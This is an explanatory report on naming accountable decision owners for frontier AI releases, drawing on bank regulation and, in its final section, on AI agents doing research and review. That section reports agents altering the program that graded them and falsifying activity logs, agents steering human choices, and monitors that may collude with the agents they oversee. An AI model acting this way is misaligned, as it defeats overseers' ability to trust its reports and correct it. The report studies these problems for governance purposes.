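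Few companies have published arrangements like these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners. Eight companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Ten described reasonably well how they make go/no-go decisions, although it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. The scores measure only what companies promised to do, and several companies have since revised their frameworks.

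Many banks organise the same work into "three lines of defence". Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, explains how an AI company could do so:

- The first line consists of the research and product managers who build the models. They manage the risks they create.
- The second consists mainly of risk, legal and compliance staff, who advise those managers and challenge them.
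- The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board, not to management.

Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility for AI risk between executives, because this can dilute it. This warning applies to Anthropic, where the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both approve Risk Reports. Two approvals are safer than one only if neither executive assumes that the other has read the evidence carefully.

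The three lines can themselves become a problem of many hands. Schuett quotes the complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He found no good studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk, even though 75% of the internal auditors in a 2015 survey said their organisation used it. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but perceived risk may not match actual risk.

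Internal auditors would be well placed to check decision records. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that they could examine how a company approves releases and overrides objections. Auditors at Larkfield could take ten past launches and check whether each record existed before the launch date. Such an audit is cheaper than testing models. Its findings also stay valid for longer, because committees change slowly while users keep finding new ways round a model's safeguards. But auditors report problems and don't stop launches. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, also warns that auditors can lose their independence from senior managers, and that their value depends on whether they are skilled enough to recognise bad practice.

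### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, citing bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with. The supervisor can also escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend, whereas an evaluator who can only look and publish has only advisory power.

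Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a fund that all the companies contribute to, and giving one supervisor outside the chief executive's control the power to stop certain actions, including the release of a model above a stated level of capability. This would make the evaluators much stronger, but it would also make them part of the decision. After a disaster, Larkfield's chief executive could say that the supervisor had seen everything and hadn't objected.

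Supervisors sometimes fail to use their powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record their decisions not to act. Otherwise, the records at a company with an embedded supervisor could show who approved a release but not which supervisor let it go ahead.

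### What happened when the UK tried this with bankers

The UK has required banks to name responsible individuals since 2016. A parliamentary commission had concluded that senior bankers escaped accountability for the failures around the 2008 financial crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Its report added that nobody is accountable unless a specific individual is.

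Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators approve the people who hold the most senior posts at a bank. Each has a written statement of their responsibilities, and the bank must draw up a map of how these fit together. Regulators also require the bank to assign certain duties, such as making sure that whistleblowing works, to a particular senior manager. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, that manager is at fault only if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank itself must certify less senior staff who could do significant harm.

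The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, reviewed the results after four years. *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reported that 94% of the senior managers surveyed and about 95% of firms had seen positive changes in behaviour. It also found that supervisors were using the rules to establish who was responsible for new risks. It was less clear whether the regime had affected pay, and firms made little use of the procedure for reporting misconduct.

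Critics questioned the headline figure. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, noted that the survey covered less than 10% of the institutions under the regime. A balanced sample of that size can still be informative. The bigger weakness is that firms were telling their own regulator whether its rules worked, and had little reason to say no. The PRA also had few similar countries to compare with the UK, so the survey can't separate the regime's effect from other changes in banking after the crisis.

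It is hard to find out how many senior managers the regulators have punished. Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct, closed 36 cases in 2025/26 and took action in 20 of them, but these totals cover all its enforcement work. Only a handful of cases against senior managers are well known. In the first, in 2018, the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020), the PRA regards the regime mainly as a supervisory tool, and cases take a long time to bring. The small number of known cases might mean that managers became more careful, or that regulators found the cases too hard to win.

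One of them closely resembles an AI release. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. Abarca had relied on a supplier to run the new system, and the PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised that supplier properly. The regulators had already fined TSB nearly £49 million, so naming an individual did not protect the company from punishment. But Abarca's fine came five years after the failure, and an AI developer would have released many more models in that time.

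The UK government now wants to halve the burden of the regime. It concluded in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) that several of the legal requirements add paperwork without improving conduct. Some firms reported thousands of yearly assessments of junior and middle-ranking staff, and several said the resulting certificates had become a formality. The plan would take these assessments out of the statute and let regulators write lighter rules. It would also remove the detailed legal provisions on statements of responsibility, although regulators could still require the statements. The bill was before the House of Lords in July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The FCA and the PRA made a first set of smaller changes in April and kept the principle that senior leaders are accountable.

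After ten years, a government keen to cut regulation chose to keep individual accountability at the top and cut the bureaucracy below it. This is modest evidence that the central idea is worth the burden it imposes. It also suggests that AI companies should start by making a few senior people accountable, though not too few. Some respondents to the government's consultation warned that cutting too many senior roles would leave gaps or overload the people who remained.

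### Objections to a single owner

Critics worry most that the named person would become a scapegoat. A company might give the title to someone junior, dismiss them after a disaster and change nothing else. The record would make this harder, because it also shows who supplied poor evidence and who ignored a warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues say the name is not meant to make one person responsible for a whole institution's failure. The TSB case shows that regulators can punish the company as well. However, a company that chooses the decision owner itself can still pick a scapegoat, so the rules should require that person to have real authority to refuse a release.

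Hindsight also makes blame unfair, because a danger looks more obvious after it has done harm. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those who knew the ending judged it more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Reviewers of a failed release would probably make the same mistake. The best protection is a record, made before the launch, of what people knew and how uncertain they were. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to ask whether staff disclosed the evidence and whether the decision owner answered the warnings, not whether the release turned out well. Larkfield could go further and have Okafor write down before each launch how likely she thinks serious misuse is. Reviewers could then compare her estimates with what happened over many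 launches.

Even fair reviews may make people defensive. Surgeons can lower their published death rates by refusing the sickest patients, and executives could similarly avoid blame by holding back useful models. They might also stop putting doubts in writing, which would defeat the purpose of the record. It helps to record decisions not to release, along with the benefits people lost by waiting, and to keep objectors' names out of the public summary. But Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that too much personal exposure makes people choose whatever is easiest to defend, and that judging the decision process reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Some stakeholders also told the PRA that firms might appoint senior managers who resembled their predecessors because regulators would find them easier to approve.

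Naming one accountable person would not necessarily add to the danger of concentrated power. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee already has management's final say, so publishing the name would make that power visible without increasing it. A company can also require one person's approval while giving a safety committee or a supervisor a veto. That brings back the trade-off that Braham and van Hees identified, because once several people have real power, responsibility can fragment or disappear. The record should therefore list everyone who could have stopped the release and what each of them did, so that an outsider would know what to ask each person.

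The most difficult objection is that nobody can understand all the evidence about a frontier model. A chief executive may know little about biology, and a biologist may know little about computer security. But the decision owner doesn't need to know how to repeat every test. Abarca's duty was to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier, not to inspect every line of code. A chief executive can ask which tests are missing, who disagrees and what would change the experts' minds. If the experts can't explain the danger well enough for anyone to judge it, the owner can refuse or limit the release. An owner who approves it anyway is responsible for taking that risk, even without understanding the model.

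### When AI agents do the research and the review

These replies assume that people produced and checked the evidence. That is changing quickly, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). AI agents write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. The share of the company's AI research and development led by agents, with people supervising and approving the results, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

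People check very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of all agent activity. Most of that activity is presumably harmless, so a low figure isn't alarming by itself. The bigger worry is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a thorough test of how well its human reviewers catch what the monitors miss.

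According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still make the important decisions about whether to release a model. But a person's approval may mean little if AI agents wrote the options and the recommendation. In one trial they cite, people's AI agents were each secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence may be smaller than the figure suggests. However, a decision owner at an AI company will usually have less time and harder material than a volunteer in a trial.

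The decision record needs some changes to handle this. If agents ran Heron 2's tests, Okafor can't just enter "AI agents" as the source of the evidence. She has to state which parts a person checked, and she is accountable for relying on the rest. Agents also shouldn't write the record of their own work. During the OpenAI tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also give every agent a human owner, a one-line purpose, no more access than that purpose requires, and an expiry date. This would stop agents from running after the person who set them up changes jobs.

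Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies publish a list of decisions that only people may make, and report any case in which an AI agent made one. They also propose testing the people who make these decisions. US airport security puts images of fake weapons on screeners' X-ray displays to test whether they notice them. An AI company could similarly plant a serious error in the evidence for a launch and see whether the decision owner catches it. If the owner repeatedly missed such errors, their approval would not be a meaningful check on releases.

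Time is the decision owner's hardest constraint. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish how long a model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. A long review can still be a bad one, but if building keeps getting faster and checking doesn't, the decision owner will approve models with more and more questions unanswered.

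An emergency would make the delays worse. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 alerts at a company whose staff can read about 50 a week. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly two years. Staff could presumably work faster in a crisis, but perhaps not fast enough. A decision owner asked to approve a launch during such a backlog should treat the unread alerts like Larkfield's three missing tests, as a reason to wait or to limit the release.

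Companies could hand more of the checking to other agents, which work as fast as the ones they watch. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that automated monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, or even collude with them. At Larkfield, an agent that reviewed Heron 2's tests might miss the same weakness as the agent that ran them, in which case its recorded agreement would add little evidence.

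According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions, but it has not yet said which. The decision to release a model should be one of them. An AI agent can be good at looking for problems, but a court can't question it under oath, and victims can't get compensation from it. If Larkfield relied on an agent's review of Heron 2, it would still need to record the name of the person who decided to trust that review.
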